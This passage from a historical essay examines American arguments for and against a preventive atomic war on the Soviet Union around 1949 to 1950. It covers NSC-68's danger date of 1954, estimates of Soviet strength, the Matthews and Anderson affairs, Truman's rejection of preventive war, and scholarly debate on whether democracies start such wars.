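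The Joint Chiefs accepted most of this, but called the psychological findings "informed opinions" on a question that nobody could settle. The historical evidence was indeed inconclusive. No country had ever suffered 70 atomic attacks in a month. Japan had surrendered after two, but it was already losing badly. Germany had killed many times 2.7 million Soviet citizens between 1941 and 1945, and the Soviet Union had kept fighting and won. Harmon's committee still thought the advantages of using the bomb early in a war would be "transcending", and it wanted the means to deliver as many bombs as possible.

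The committee's most important finding for preventive war was that the United States did not know enough to assign a target to any of the bombs planners had reserved for Soviet atomic plants. It also found no evidence that the raids on the 70 cities would destroy any significant part of the atomic programme. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb three and a half months later, and a preventive attack that spring might have killed more than two million people without preventing the test.

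### Western Europe as a hostage

According to the hostage argument, the Soviet army deterred an American first strike because it could overrun Western Europe in reply. Even if only the United States had atomic bombs, a war would begin with the loss of the countries that Washington most wanted to protect, because burning Soviet cities would not stop Soviet divisions. Harmon and colleagues also expected the Soviets to rebuild partly with steel from the satellite states and conquered areas, which would relieve some of their shortage, though it would take more than a year to draw substantially on these sources. NSC-68, the policy review of 1950, repeated the doubt that atomic bombing could keep the Soviets out of Western Europe.

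Allied governments had even stronger reasons to object. A preventive war would have made a possible Soviet invasion almost certain, and their people would have lived under occupation while Americans fought from overseas. They were glad that the United States had the bomb, as NSC-30 recognised, but they wanted it to avert war. The British could also have refused to let American bombers use their airfields.

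Truman never proposed a first strike, so no ally had to refuse one, and the allies' opposition has to be inferred from how exposed they were. Their behaviour over West German rearmament supports that inference. *Stuck Onshore*, an article on why the United States failed to withdraw its troops from Europe in these years, argues that the allies feared the Soviets would attack before rearmament was complete. Governments so worried about provoking Moscow are unlikely to have welcomed an American attack on it.

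A supporter of preventive war could reasonably reply that the Soviet army would still be able to overrun Western Europe in a later war, when Moscow would also have atomic bombs. The hostage argument still holds if waiting makes that war less likely or gives Western Europe time to build an army that could stop a Soviet advance. The United States signed the North Atlantic Treaty in April 1949 partly in the hope that waiting would do at least one of these.

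### How strong the Soviet army really was

Western governments usually expressed the Soviet threat as a number of divisions. In *NATO the first five years 1949-1954*, Lord Ismay gave the official figure of 175 and wrote that it had stayed fairly constant since 1947. Later scholars, including the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, argued that this number greatly overstated what the Soviet army could do.

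The Western count of 175 Soviet divisions was close, but it was wrong to assume that all of them were ready to fight. In the Naval Historical Center's *Stalin's Cold War Military Machine* (1991), David Isby reports that the Soviets cut their army from 590 divisions to 158 between 1945 and 1948, which left it about a tenth below the Western figure. Many of the remaining divisions had shrunk to the size of a regiment and would have had to call up men before they could fight as divisions. The Soviets kept 29 divisions at high readiness in the forward areas, including their zones of Germany and Austria.

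Estimates of manpower were also too high. *Russian Army's Strength* (1948), in the New Zealand newspaper Press, reports that in March 1948 an American army spokesman put the Soviet army and security troops at three million, and the air force and navy at just over another million. Isby, citing a Soviet official history, gives a total of 2,874,000. If the Soviet figure covers all the services, the American one was about 40 per cent higher, though the security troops may explain part of the gap.

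Soviet war plans were more cautious than Washington feared. Under the 1946 plan, the forces in Germany were to throw back a Western offensive while reinforcements mobilised behind them. The Soviet authorities published the plan in 1989, when its release suited Mikhail Gorbachev's effort to persuade the world that Soviet strategy was defensive. Isby warns against reading too much into it. In 1945 the Soviets had turned a defensive deployment in the Far East into a devastating attack on Japan within three months.

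At least some American analysts understood that the Soviet threat depended on calling up reserves, even if the public figure of 175 divisions obscured this. A US Army study of 1946 predicted that by 1948 the Soviets could field 84 divisions against Europe after five days of mobilisation, and 270 after thirty.

After a surprise American attack, Soviet commanders would have had to call up their reserves while bombs were falling on their cities, and it looks doubtful that they would have reached the Rhine within ten days. They would probably still have taken much of Western Europe, but more slowly, because TROJAN would have left most of the railways working and the Western armies were very weak. Surprise would also have been hard to achieve while the bombs and much of their equipment still had to cross the Atlantic.

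The Soviets also seem to have intended to invade Western Europe if war came. Holloway finds from fragmentary evidence that by 1950 Soviet planners expected the same kind of war as the Americans did, in which an American atomic air offensive would fail to defeat the Soviet Union and a large Soviet offensive would aim to drive the Western powers out of Europe and the Middle East. The hostage argument was therefore broadly right, although Washington exaggerated how quickly the Soviets could carry out the threat.

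The exaggeration mattered most in 1948, when demobilisation had brought the Soviet army to its low point and an American attack would have put Western Europe in the least danger. But the American atomic stockpile was still small. As it grew, the Soviets strengthened their forward forces, bringing two of their armies in Germany back up to strength after the Berlin crisis.

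## NSC-68 and the danger date of 1954

After August 1949, a preventive war could no longer keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. At most, it could come before the Soviets had enough bombs to cripple the United States. In the spring of 1950, American officials estimated that the Soviets would have that many by the middle of 1954. Their report, the National Security Council's *NSC 68* (1950), gave supporters of preventive war a deadline, but one of its chapters argues against such a war.

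Truman ordered the review on 31 January 1950, the day he approved research on the hydrogen bomb. In a lecture reprinted in Nitze and Drew's *NSC-68* (1994), Paul Nitze, who led the drafting, recalled that the dispute over the new weapon had come down to whether the Soviets could build one too. In January Truman's advisers told him that they could. A successful American test would create pressure to stockpile hydrogen bombs, and nobody could say when the country should use them without reviewing its war plans as a whole. The review let Truman approve the research and put off that harder question. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense* reports that the National Security Council had already called for a report on American objectives on 5 January, after a proposal from Admiral Sidney Souers. By then the Communists had won the civil war in China.

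### Nitze and his drafters

Nitze, a former Wall Street banker, had replaced George Kennan as director of the Policy Planning Staff on 1 January. *NSC-68*, a chapter of the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, lists John Paton Davies, a China specialist, and Louis Halle, an academic, among his team. An Air Force general, Truman Landon, represented the Joint Chiefs. Nitze had worked on the Strategic Bombing Survey after the war and concluded that American weakness provoked the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor. He thought the United States should therefore be too strong to attack. General Orvil Anderson had used another volume of the same survey to argue for destroying hostile forces before they were ready.

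His main opponent was Louis Johnson, the secretary of defense, who had promised Truman to hold the military budget to about $13 billion. Johnson met Acheson, now secretary of state, and the drafters on 22 March, but he said he had not read the draft, refused to hear its conclusions and stormed out. He eventually signed it because Acheson, the three service secretaries and all the Joint Chiefs had already endorsed it.

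Nitze thought the military budget would have to rise to about $40 billion a year, but NSC-68 contains no figure. In a 1993 lecture, he explained that Acheson wanted the government to choose a policy before it discussed the cost. Forty years earlier, he had told a seminar that the drafters would never have got the signatures they needed if the paper had included a figure. Given how Johnson behaved, Nitze's explanation to the seminar is more convincing.

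### McMahon and Borden

NSC-68 says that "some Americans" favoured a preventive war in the near future, but it does not name them. Some were probably officers like those Gentile describes. In Congress, the people closest to the idea were Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut, who chaired the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, and William Borden, the committee's executive director.

Borden had flown bombers over occupied Europe. Returning from a mission in November 1944, he saw a German V-2 rocket heading for London, and it convinced him that rockets would one day reach the United States. His 1946 book, *There Will Be No Time*, argued that an atomic war was inevitable without a world government. The next year, he and two friends from Yale wrote what they called the "Inflammatory Document", which urged Truman to give Moscow an atomic ultimatum. "Let Stalin decide: atomic war or atomic peace,"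 they wrote. McMahon hired him in 1948, when Borden was 28.

Late in 1949, Borden drafted a long letter in McMahon's name, *Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (McMahon) to President Truman*, urging an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. McMahon wrote that one such bomb might destroy 1,000 square miles, which would otherwise take about 143 fission bombs. He argued that an attacker could use a few hydrogen bombs on the enemy's industrial areas, save its fission bombs for the enemy's air bases, and so might escape with little injury.

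The letter contains most of the reasoning behind preventive war. McMahon believed that arms races lead to war. He warned that the Kremlin gained more fissionable material "with each day, week, and month that passes", and that if war came only after Russia had a stockpile, Western civilisation might crumble whoever won. A reader who accepted all this could easily conclude that the United States should fight soon. McMahon instead asked Truman to start building the weapon and to go before the United Nations at once, tell it that both countries could make such a bomb, and appeal again for international control. After Truman's decision, according to the Federation of American Scientists, McMahon similarly pleaded in the Senate for a spectacular new attempt to avert atomic war.

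McMahon and Borden matter here because they believed that time was on Moscow's side and that war was likely, and the drafters had to explain why people who believed this should still not want to strike first. This letter does not show that McMahon wanted to attack the Soviet Union, though Borden had advocated an ultimatum in 1947, before he worked for the committee.

### How the drafters arrived at 1954

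NSC-68 starts from a CIA estimate of Soviet bomb production, which the State Department, the armed services and the Atomic Energy Commission had accepted. It assumes that 40 to 60 per cent of the bombs the Soviets sent would reach their targets. The third column below applies that rate to each year's estimate. The last column gives later mid-year estimates of the actual Soviet stockpile, calculated as the midpoint between consecutive year-end figures in CNDP India's table.

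| Middle of | Soviet bombs, estimate in NSC-68 | Bombs on target at 40–60 per cent | Soviet bombs, later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 10–20 | 4–12 | 3 |
| 1951 | 25–45 | 10–27 | 15 |
| 1952 | 45–90 | 18–54 | 38 |
| 1953 | 70–135 | 28–81 | 85 |
| 1954 | 200 | 80–120 | 135 |

At the middle of the range, 200 Soviet bombs would mean 100 explosions on American targets, which NSC-68 said would "seriously damage this country". It therefore called the day the Soviets had 200 bombs a critical date, and 1954 became known as the year of maximum danger.

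The estimate was several times too high for 1950, about right for 1953 and too high by roughly half for 1954. By later figures, the Soviet Union reached 200 warheads only at the end of 1955, some eighteen months after the danger date. That is a fairly small error for a forecast about a closed country, especially since the later figures are also rough. NSC-68 acknowledged that the estimate would be too low if there were undiscovered Soviet plants and too high if the Soviets had operating difficulties. The two-year gap between the first and second Soviet tests suggests that they did have such difficulties.

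The figure for 1954 is odd, though, because it is a single number where every earlier year has a range, and it is higher than the earlier estimates suggest. From 1951 the upper estimates rise by 45 bombs a year, which would give 180 in mid-1954. The lower estimates rise by 15, then 20, then 25. If that pattern had continued, they would have reached 200 around the beginning of 1957, giving a planner who trusted them more than two extra years. The analysts may have expected new Soviet plants to open, but the table comes with no explanation of the jump.

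NSC-68 was further off about aircraft, assuming that the Soviet Union already had more bombers than it needed to deliver its bombs. Before 1956, Soviet crews could have reached most American cities only on one-way flights, if at all. Even with 200 bombs in 1954, the Soviet Union would have had great trouble exploding 100 of them in the United States.

NSC-68 treated 200 Soviet bombs as a serious danger, even though the United States would have about 1,700, because a surprise attack on bomber bases and industry together might cancel out the American advantage. It warned that two large arsenals in that position might be "an incitement to war" instead of a deterrent. Nitze gave a second reason in his lecture, which was that by 1954 the Soviets would be able to do enough damage to deter the United States from using nuclear weapons first against Soviet territory. That made 1954 roughly the last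 year in which the United States could start a preventive war without expecting terrible retaliation.

### "The Third Course—War"

NSC-68 compared four courses of action: continuing with existing policies, isolation, war, and a rapid build-up of the non-communist countries' strength. It predicted that under existing programmes the United States would grow weaker relative to the Soviet Union each year. Washington would have to answer small Soviet moves with total war or not at all, and its allies would drift towards neutrality. NSC-68 expected isolation to give Moscow most of Europe and Asia. It also warned that isolation might end in an American surprise attack, because Americans facing a Soviet bloc that large could come to see a first strike as their last chance.

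NSC-68 defined preventive war as an attack "not provoked by a military attack upon us or our allies", and described two arguments its supporters made. The first was that the Soviet Union was already at war with the free world and held back from all-out force only because it did not yet suit Soviet purposes, so the United States should fight too. The second was that democracies might never mobilise enough strength to stop the Soviets unless they were actually at war. NSC-68 called this "a powerful argument in the light of history", and recent history supported it, since the United States had armed fully in the 1940s only after Japan attacked. NSC-68 replied that the free world had to prove the argument wrong, which expressed a hope more than it rebutted the argument.

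NSC-68's chapter on war omits the argument that made 1954 so alarming, which was that the United States would have to fight later and on worse terms. NSC-68 provides the evidence for this argument but addresses it only under the fourth course, arguing there that the United States could stop the decline.

NSC-68 objected to preventive war on military grounds because the war would be long. It expected an atomic attack to be a powerful blow but not to force the Kremlin to capitulate. Soviet forces could still overrun most or all of Eurasia, and the fighting that followed would destroy the free institutions of Western Europe, which was the hostage argument. The Harmon committee had reached much the same view of bombing a year earlier. But NSC-68 did not expect the United States to lose. Elsewhere it judged that a heavy first blow could damage Soviet supply so badly that the United States might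 gain general military superiority in a long war. A supporter of preventive war could have replied that the country's prospects would never be better.

The moral objection was therefore important to the case against preventive war. NSC-68 said that a surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans. The public would probably support the war once it began, but responsibility for starting it would be "morally corrosive", because many people would doubt that their government had honestly tried everything else. An earlier chapter had said that a free society could use force only when the need was clear and the overwhelming majority accepted it as an unavoidable exception. A secret attack could not meet this standard, because the public would have no chance to judge the need for it beforehand. NSC-68 concluded that the United States could go to war only in reaction to obvious aggression.

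NSC-68 predicted that the same doubts would make it hard to build a stable peace. They would be even more common in Western Europe, particularly after a Soviet occupation, since the occupiers would have killed the people best able to argue for the American side. The United States would then be trying to organise a new international order among survivors who blamed it for the war. NSC-68 also predicted that victory would do little to settle the contest of ideas, and that a Soviet system or something like it would soon return.

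War did turn Germany and Japan from dictatorships into countries that American officials were planning, by 1950, to bring into the Western camp, but only after the Allies had occupied them and rebuilt their governments. McMahon, who was far more willing than the drafters to contemplate a war, thought the United States lacked the manpower to invade and occupy Russia. The drafters did not want to invade, and they ruled out demanding unconditional surrender because it would unite Russians behind the regime. A preventive war would have had to change the Soviet government from the air, and the drafters' pessimism about that seems justified.

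NSC-68 admitted that nobody could measure these moral and political considerations, but held that they were weighty enough to rule out an attack. It allowed the United States to strike first only if the strike was demonstrably a counter-attack against a blow "on its way or about to be delivered". It added in a parenthesis that landing the first blow was becoming more valuable, so American forces should be ready to hit the Soviets before a Soviet attack arrived, if possible. This is preemption, which remained part of American thinking after preventive war had dropped out.

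The exception depended on warning that the United States might not get. On 2 February Nitze had told his staff that, in the informal opinion of the Joint Chiefs, the Soviets could now begin a major attack without the usual signs of mobilisation. If that was true, a president who waited for proof of an imminent attack might act too late, but acting on weaker evidence might start the preventive war that NSC-68 had rejected.

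NSC-68 also dismissed the atomic ultimatum, though in a single clause. It said the United States was "not prepared to threaten the use of our present atomic superiority" to force an agreement, as part of its explanation of why negotiations would fail for the time being. It stated this as a fact about American policy and did not argue for it.

NSC-68 also rejected a promise never to use atomic weapons first. Two weeks before Truman ordered the review, Nitze had advised Acheson to begin such a study with a presumption in favour of using the bomb only in retaliation. By April he and his colleagues thought that a public promise would frighten the allies and look weak to Moscow, because the West had too few troops to defend Europe without atomic bombs.

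### Pushing the date back

The fourth course was NSC-68's answer to the wasting-asset argument. The danger in 1954 depended partly on Soviet production, which the United States could not control, and partly on American defences staying as weak as current plans would leave them. NSC-68 proposed better radar warning, more fighters, civil defence, a larger atomic arsenal, and stronger American and allied armies and navies.

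Suppose that better defences halved the share of Soviet bombs reaching their targets, from 50 per cent to 25. The Soviets would then need 400 bombs to land the same 100, which would take them longer to build. Protecting American bombers would also help, since a surprise attack would be less attractive if enough survived to retaliate. The drafters hoped that the danger date would in this way be, "so to speak, pushed into the future". The delay, which they did not expect to last for ever, was meant to give the Soviet system time to change.

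The United States could afford the military buildup that NSC-68 proposed. NSC-68 put American output in 1949 at $255 billion and Soviet output at $65 billion. The Soviets were spending 14 per cent of their output on the military, or about $9 billion, and the Americans 6 per cent, or about $15 billion. Soviet money bought more fighting power because Soviet soldiers and civilians lived so poorly, but the Soviet economy was already close to its limit. In an emergency the United States could raise the share of its output going to defence, foreign aid and investment from 22 per cent to more than half. The American position was getting worse largely because Washington had chosen to spend little on maintaining it. A state whose lead is shrinking because it spends little has less need of a preventive war than one that has already done all it can.

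The build-up had its own risks. Some of the consultants whom Nitze brought in, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, raised versions of what scholars now call the security dilemma, in which a country arming for its own defence may frighten its rival into arming too, or into attacking. According to *America's Cold Warrior*, this did not persuade Nitze, who blamed the Cold War on Soviet probing that he thought had begun when the United States demobilised in 1945. The drafters accepted that the build-up would raise the risk of war for a time, but they used this as a reason to start at once, while the American atomic lead could still protect it.

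### The trouble with a danger date

Critics say fixed danger dates make threats look larger and more certain than they are. The 1954 date, for example, assumed a high estimate of Soviet production, a Soviet surprise attack, bombers able to reach their targets and no improvement in American defences. Each assumption was reasonable as a precaution, but together they described something close to the worst case. A date also suggests a sudden change, although a Soviet Union with 180 bombs would have been almost as dangerous as one with 200.

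Readers can also forget the qualifications. NSC-68 concluded that the Soviet Union would be able to make a devastating surprise attack "within the next four or five years", which allows for 1955. The National Security Resources Board (NSRB), which planned how to mobilise the economy, then advised assuming that the Soviets could strike "a lethal atomic blow" by mid-1954 at the latest. The Board had turned serious damage into a lethal blow and treated an estimated date as the latest possible one. In a table of the programme's costs from the same discussions, civil defence spending rises from nothing in 1950 to a peak of $3.6 billion in 1954.

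Nitze later complained that people had misunderstood the date. He said the drafters had never predicted a war in 1954 or believed that the Kremlin had a timetable for attack. They meant that 1954 would be a year of increased danger if the United States did nothing. That is a fair account of what they wrote, but they also wanted to persuade, and it is much easier to persuade people with a single year than with a range of estimates. Acheson recalled that the purpose was to "bludgeon the mass mind" of top officials, and Nitze told his colleagues in March 1950 that they needed "a gospel which lends itself to preaching".

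The deeper disagreement was about what the Soviets would do with their bombs. Charles Bohlen, one of the State Department's leading experts on the Soviet Union, argued that Soviet leaders cared most about keeping power at home, then about holding their satellites, and only after that about spreading communism. Kennan agreed that the draft exaggerated their desire to expand. If they were right, Stalin was unlikely to risk his rule on a surprise attack just because he had 200 bombs, and the date marked when he would be able to attack but was no evidence that he would. Nitze changed some of the wording but never satisfied them. He conceded in 1993 that some of the intelligence had been badly inflated, including the figure of 175 combat-ready Soviet divisions. He also noted that others had thought the drafters wrong about Soviet ideology, and he left it to historians to judge the evidence. Eisenhower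 later gave up planning for a fixed year of readiness.

A danger date also makes preventive war more tempting if the government does not fund the alternative to war. Someone who believed the 1954 date and expected Congress to refuse the money had few options besides war and decline. Truman received the report in April 1950 and sent it back on the 12th, asking what the programmes would cost. The Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War* describes it as apparently headed for oblivion by then. Truman had still not approved it when North Korea invaded the South on 25 June.

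## Matthews, Anderson and the "Pearl Harbor in reverse" objection, 1950

On 25 August 1950, two months into the Korean War, the secretary of the Navy publicly recommended preventive war, which NSC-68 had rejected in secret. Within about a week, the State Department disowned his speech, the Air Force suspended a general who had gone further, and Truman told the country that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

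### Matthews's speech

Francis Matthews, an Omaha lawyer and prominent Catholic layman, had run the Navy for fifteen months without making much impression. TIME's *Off to Ireland* reports that, when asked about his naval experience at the time of his appointment, he said he had a rowboat at his summer home. He gave his speech at the 150th anniversary of the Boston naval shipyard, to an audience TIME put at 100,000.

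The historian Andrew Pace's *What Are We Waiting For* summarises Matthews's argument. Matthews said that the patriots of the American Revolution had become "aggressors for freedom" by starting a war with Britain, and that Americans should now be willing to become "aggressors for peace". The country should first prepare to resist any attack, and then declare that it would pay "any price, even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". Matthews admitted that this would be a new role for a democracy, but did not think Americans could refuse it.

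The history was shaky. After the first shots at Lexington in 1775, the patriots collected sworn statements that British troops had fired first, which suggests they were not proud to be seen as aggressors. The proposal was also vaguer than it sounded. Moscow could avoid a war to "compel cooperation" by cooperating, so Matthews was closer to Bertrand Russell's ultimatum than to an immediate attack. Unlike Russell, however, he did not say what he wanted the Soviets to accept.

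John Hearne, the Irish ambassador in Washington, offered his government a kinder reading in *Aggressors for Peace* (Hearne, 1950). He suggested that Matthews might have meant only that the United States should declare war if Moscow drew American forces into so many separate battles that the country itself was in danger. But that would be a response to Soviet attacks, which does not require becoming an aggressor. Hearne himself thought that the speech, taken literally, so clearly treated war as an instrument of policy that the administration had to repudiate it at once.

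The next day, the State Department announced that Matthews's remarks did not represent American policy and that the United States "does not favor instituting a war of any kind" (Elton Fay, *Military, State Department Heads Wrangle Over Threat Of Global War With Russia*, Associated Press, 1950). Matthews stood by the speech but said he had spoken only for himself. On 27 August Philip Jessup, one of Acheson's ambassadors, said in a broadcast that dropping atomic bombs on Moscow was "not the American way of doing things". He also objected on practical grounds, saying that an attack would solve no problems and would create "many new and terribly difficult" ones (quoted in the left-wing weekly *National Guardian*, 1950).

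The episode did little harm to Matthews's career. Truman was angry, but TIME reported that it "blew over", and Matthews kept his job for almost another year, though he rarely spoke up again. In 1951 Truman nominated him as ambassador to Ireland. Some weeks before the Boston speech, Matthews had told Hearne at dinner that the Dublin embassy was his great ambition, which is evidence against reading the nomination as exile. Hearne had also heard that Admiral Leahy had already asked Truman to find Matthews a diplomatic post "in the interests of the United States Navy".

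### Anderson's interview

General Orvil Anderson, who in 1947 had called the building of a hostile force an act of war, was by now commandant of the Air War College at Maxwell Field in Alabama. According to TIME's *The Five Nests*, he would talk privately to officers there for three or four hours on the advisability of an atomic attack on Russia. A few days after Matthews's speech, a reporter from the Montgomery Advertiser asked whether he would say the same on the record, and he did.

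"We're at war, damn it," Anderson said. He denied advocating preventive war and claimed to advocate only "the shedding of illusions". He said the United States should ask Stalin whether he meant to destroy it, and if Stalin said yes, civilisation demanded that Americans act. He added that Stalin had been saying yes all the time. Anderson said he could "break up Russia's five A-bomb nests in a week" if ordered to, and he thought he could explain to Christ why he had wanted to do it before it was too late. History News Network's *Quote of the Day* (2006) gives a longer version, in which Anderson said that bombs used in time could "immobilize a foe" before the foe committed his crime.

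Anderson's plan was much more definite than Matthews's. It had a target and a schedule, and it set no real condition that Moscow could meet, but he lacked the target intelligence to carry it out. He later said that he had picked the number five out of the air, and a year earlier the Harmon committee had been unable to pick targets in the Soviet atomic programme. A week of bombing could not have destroyed sites that nobody had located. The Soviets also had a handful of finished weapons, which they could have kept elsewhere.

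General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, suspended Anderson from command of the college on or about 1 September and ordered a formal investigation. Vandenberg announced that the Air Force was "primarily an instrument for peace". Anderson had taken the job in 1946, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Major General Orvil Anderson*, because he wanted to spend the rest of his career shaping the service's future thinkers. The Air Force next assigned him to a technical training wing at Wichita Falls, Texas, which trained mechanics and riggers and, as TIME remarked, had nothing to do with global strategy. He retired before the end of the year.

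Writers often quote John von Neumann alongside Anderson, for his supposed remark about bombing the Soviets today instead of tomorrow. The usual source is a Life magazine article from February 1957, which dates the remark to 1950. The quotation is second-hand, and von Neumann had no chance to correct it because he had died a few weeks before the article appeared. The remark is in character, since he told a congressional committee in 1955 that he was violently anti-communist and more militaristic than most people, but he left no worked-out plan for a war. The committee was considering his appointment to the Atomic Energy Commission, and his opinions did not stop him from getting the post.

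### Truman's address

Truman addressed the country by radio on the evening of 1 September 1950. He spoke mostly about Korea, where United Nations forces held only about 3,500 square miles. In the seventh of eight points on American aims, he said that Americans did not believe in "aggressive or preventive war", which he called the weapon of "dictators, not of free democratic countries" (Truman Library, 1950). Eisenhower also publicly rejected preventive war four years later.

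Truman gave no argument for this, but said what kind of country the United States was and left the listener to draw the conclusion. The points around it suggest why he wanted to say it that week. In the third he promised that the United States did not want the Korean fighting to become a general war, and in the fourth he appealed to the Chinese people to stay out. He was also about to expand the armed forces from a million and a half to nearly three million. Doing that while one of his service secretaries talked of starting a war was likely to worry both enemies and friends, so Truman had good reason to reassure them, whatever he believed about the morality of starting one.

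He later wrote in his memoirs, in a passage that Gentile quotes, that it was foolish to think war could stop war, since "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." He was assuming that peace could still be kept, but Anderson believed that it was already lost, or soon would be, and that the choice was between two wars.

### The objection

The objection is usually called "Pearl Harbor in reverse". The phrase is best known from October 1962, when Attorney General Robert Kennedy used it to argue against a surprise air strike on the Soviet missiles in Cuba. Someone may well have said it earlier, since the comparison is obvious, but Truman did not use it in his address. He mentioned "the Japanese generals" there only once, to say that they had made a mistake in underestimating American industry. The argument is older than the phrase, and much of it is already in NSC-68's moral passage.

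The objection starts from Americans' condemnation of Japan for attacking in December 1941, while the two countries were at peace and their diplomats were still talking. *Historical Trends on Preemption* points out that such an attack is wrong both because it starts a war and because it deceives, since two countries at peace are entitled to assume that they will stay at peace until one of them announces otherwise. In November 1948 an Allied tribunal in Tokyo convicted Japan's wartime leaders of waging aggressive war, and the United States helped to hang some of them. Less than two years later, Anderson was proposing a very similar attack on the Soviet Union.

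Pearl Harbor ended the argument among Americans over whether to fight, because nobody could say that the United States had chosen the war. An American first strike would give Stalin that advantage. Soviet citizens, attacked without warning, would probably fight harder, as the Harmon committee expected, while Americans argued over whether the war had been necessary.

Finally, few allies would have followed the United States into a war in which it was the aggressor. Truman said in his address that 53 of the 59 members of the United Nations supported the action in Korea and that 30 of them had promised concrete help, but they were supporting a war to punish an aggressor.

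Anderson could have replied that Japan attacked to protect a war of conquest, whereas he wanted to stop one. That is a real difference, but it depends on his being right about Stalin's intentions, and Japan's leaders had also persuaded themselves that they were defending their country against a stronger power that was strangling it. He could also have called for an open declaration of intent, as Matthews did, since nobody could fairly call a war that follows a public warning a Pearl Harbor. But a warning would have let the Soviets hide their bombs, scatter their aircraft and start moving troops westward. The objection is therefore strongest against a surprise attack, the kind of preventive war most likely to work.

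### What the public would have supported

Truman and NSC-68 assumed that Americans would be uneasy about starting a war. Polls from the period only partly support this. In August 1950, when American troops in Korea were close to defeat, Gallup asked about using the atomic bomb there and found 60 per cent against it and 28 per cent in favour. The mood changed after China entered the war. In December pollsters asked people to say in their own words what the United States should do if the Chinese kept sending "hundreds of thousands of troops into Korea, far outnumbering our forces". According to Frog in Well's *1950 Gallup Poll on Chinese Troops in Korea* (2006), 26 per cent wanted to use the bomb if necessary, though not on Russia, and 2 per cent wanted to attack Russia.

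The 2 per cent counts only those who suggested attacking Russia unprompted when asked about China. More people might have agreed if the interviewer had suggested it. In 1951 Gallup asked about atomic weapons in an all-out war with Russia, and 67 per cent thought the United States should drop an atomic bomb first, while 20 per cent would use one only if the United States came under attack. Most Americans accepted using atomic weapons first once a war had begun. But the question assumed a war, so it does not measure how many would have started one.

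A poll from the spring of 1951 comes closer, though it concerns China. TIME reported that after Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur from command in the Far East, 54 per cent supported MacArthur's proposals to blockade the Chinese coast and bomb bases in Manchuria, but only 30 per cent wanted to start an all-out war with China. Chinese forces were already killing American soldiers by then, so support for starting a war with a country that was not doing so would presumably have been lower. In 1955 The Harvard Crimson reported on a survey by the sociologist Samuel Stouffer, who found that 61 per cent still wanted to try talking to the Russians. Most would fight them as a last resort, but Stouffer concluded that Americans were "not trigger-happy".

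Matthews, however, received letters supporting preventive war, including one with the words of a marching song called "What Are We Waiting For". Pace has read these letters and finds that many Americans backed preventive war because they thought of atomic bombs as silver bullets. They had little idea how few bombs existed or how hard they were to deliver. People who write to a politician after a speech are not a representative sample of the public, so we cannot judge from the letters how common this view was. The letters do suggest that some of the support came from ignorance that government secrecy had helped to create.

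Together, the polls suggest that a president who wanted a preventive war would have started with the support of a minority, perhaps a fairly large one. He might have won over many of the rest once the attack was under way, and NSC-68 had predicted such a shift. Public opinion made it harder to prepare openly for a preventive war, but it probably could not have stopped one.

### Do democracies start preventive wars?

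Scholars have argued over whether the norm against starting wars held the United States back. The political scientist Scott Silverstone (2004), in *The Ethical Limits to Preventive War*, thinks it mattered a great deal. As the Soviet Union acquired its own bombs, he writes, American statesmen and scholars readily accepted that a democracy, and theirs in particular, could not start a preventive war. Citing Truman's address and NSC-68, he takes this as a sign that they strongly rejected preventive war on moral grounds as a way to stop the shift in power. *Historical Trends on Preemption* considers several explanations for American restraint and ranks moral aversion to starting wars as probably the most important.

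Truman's address is the weaker half of Silverstone's evidence. A president who had rejected preventive war only because he expected to lose Western Europe would still have told the public that free countries do not start such wars. NSC-68 is better evidence because it was secret and did not have to please voters, yet it still gave the moral objection considerable weight. The 1947 report on the Bikini tests is indirect evidence. It called on Americans to revise their attitudes to aggression, which would have been unnecessary if those attitudes had not been an obstacle to striking first. Even Anderson felt he had to deny advocating preventive war, although he was advocating it.

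In *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992), Randall Schweller makes the more sweeping claim that declining authoritarian leaders have usually preferred preventive war but that no democracy has ever started one. He argues that democracies facing a rising rival have responded in other ways, depending on the rival's type of government. If he is right, American restraint in 1950 needs no special explanation, because any democracy would have done the same.

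In his 2008 presidential address to the International Studies Association, *Preventive War and Democratic Politics*, Jack Levy, who has written on preventive war since the 1980s, doubted the claim that democracies never fight preventive wars. Several cases give good grounds for doubt. Israel, a democracy, attacked Egypt in 1956 partly because new Soviet-bloc arms were about to make Egypt much stronger, and in 1981 it bombed an Iraqi reactor. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons it feared Iraq might have later. Each case is debatable, but "never" is hard to defend without choosing a definition that excludes the awkward ones. Levy also points out that historians find preventive reasoning behind many decisions for war, and that such wars are primarily about power, more than any particular quarrel. Democracies can lose power to a rival as easily as dictatorships can, so they can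 have the same motive.

*Historical Trends on Preemption* adds that the record is suspect because people dislike admitting, and tend to forget, that democracies have planned to start wars. Geis and Wagner (2008), in *From Democratic Peace to Democratic Distinctiveness*, likewise criticise what they call democracy exceptionalism in peace research generally.

Silverstone can be right about 1950 even if Schweller is wrong about democracies, because the norm could have been strong in the United States just after a war that began at Pearl Harbor and weaker in other times and places. But the summer of 1950 is a poor test of the norm, because prudence was also a reason not to attack. Hearne thought the fighting in Korea proved that the United States was not ready for a general war. To show that the norm by itself stopped anyone, one would need a case in which a president refused to attack even though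 an attack looked likely to succeed with bearable losses.

The norm is also hard to separate from prudence. A president with no scruples would still have had to deal with allies and voters who had them. If the British would have closed their airfields because they thought a first strike was wrong, then their moral objection was one of the practical obstacles.

### What the punishments were for

The timing of Anderson's punishment suggests that in both affairs the government was reacting to publicity rather than enforcing a moral rule. Anderson had lectured future Air Force commanders for hours at a time on the case for an atomic attack, and his lectures were well known. If the government had objected to the idea itself, the lectures were surely worse than the interview. He lost his job only after a newspaper printed his views, in a week when Matthews had already embarrassed the administration.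 Gentile also thinks Vandenberg removed him for challenging official policy in public and frightening people.

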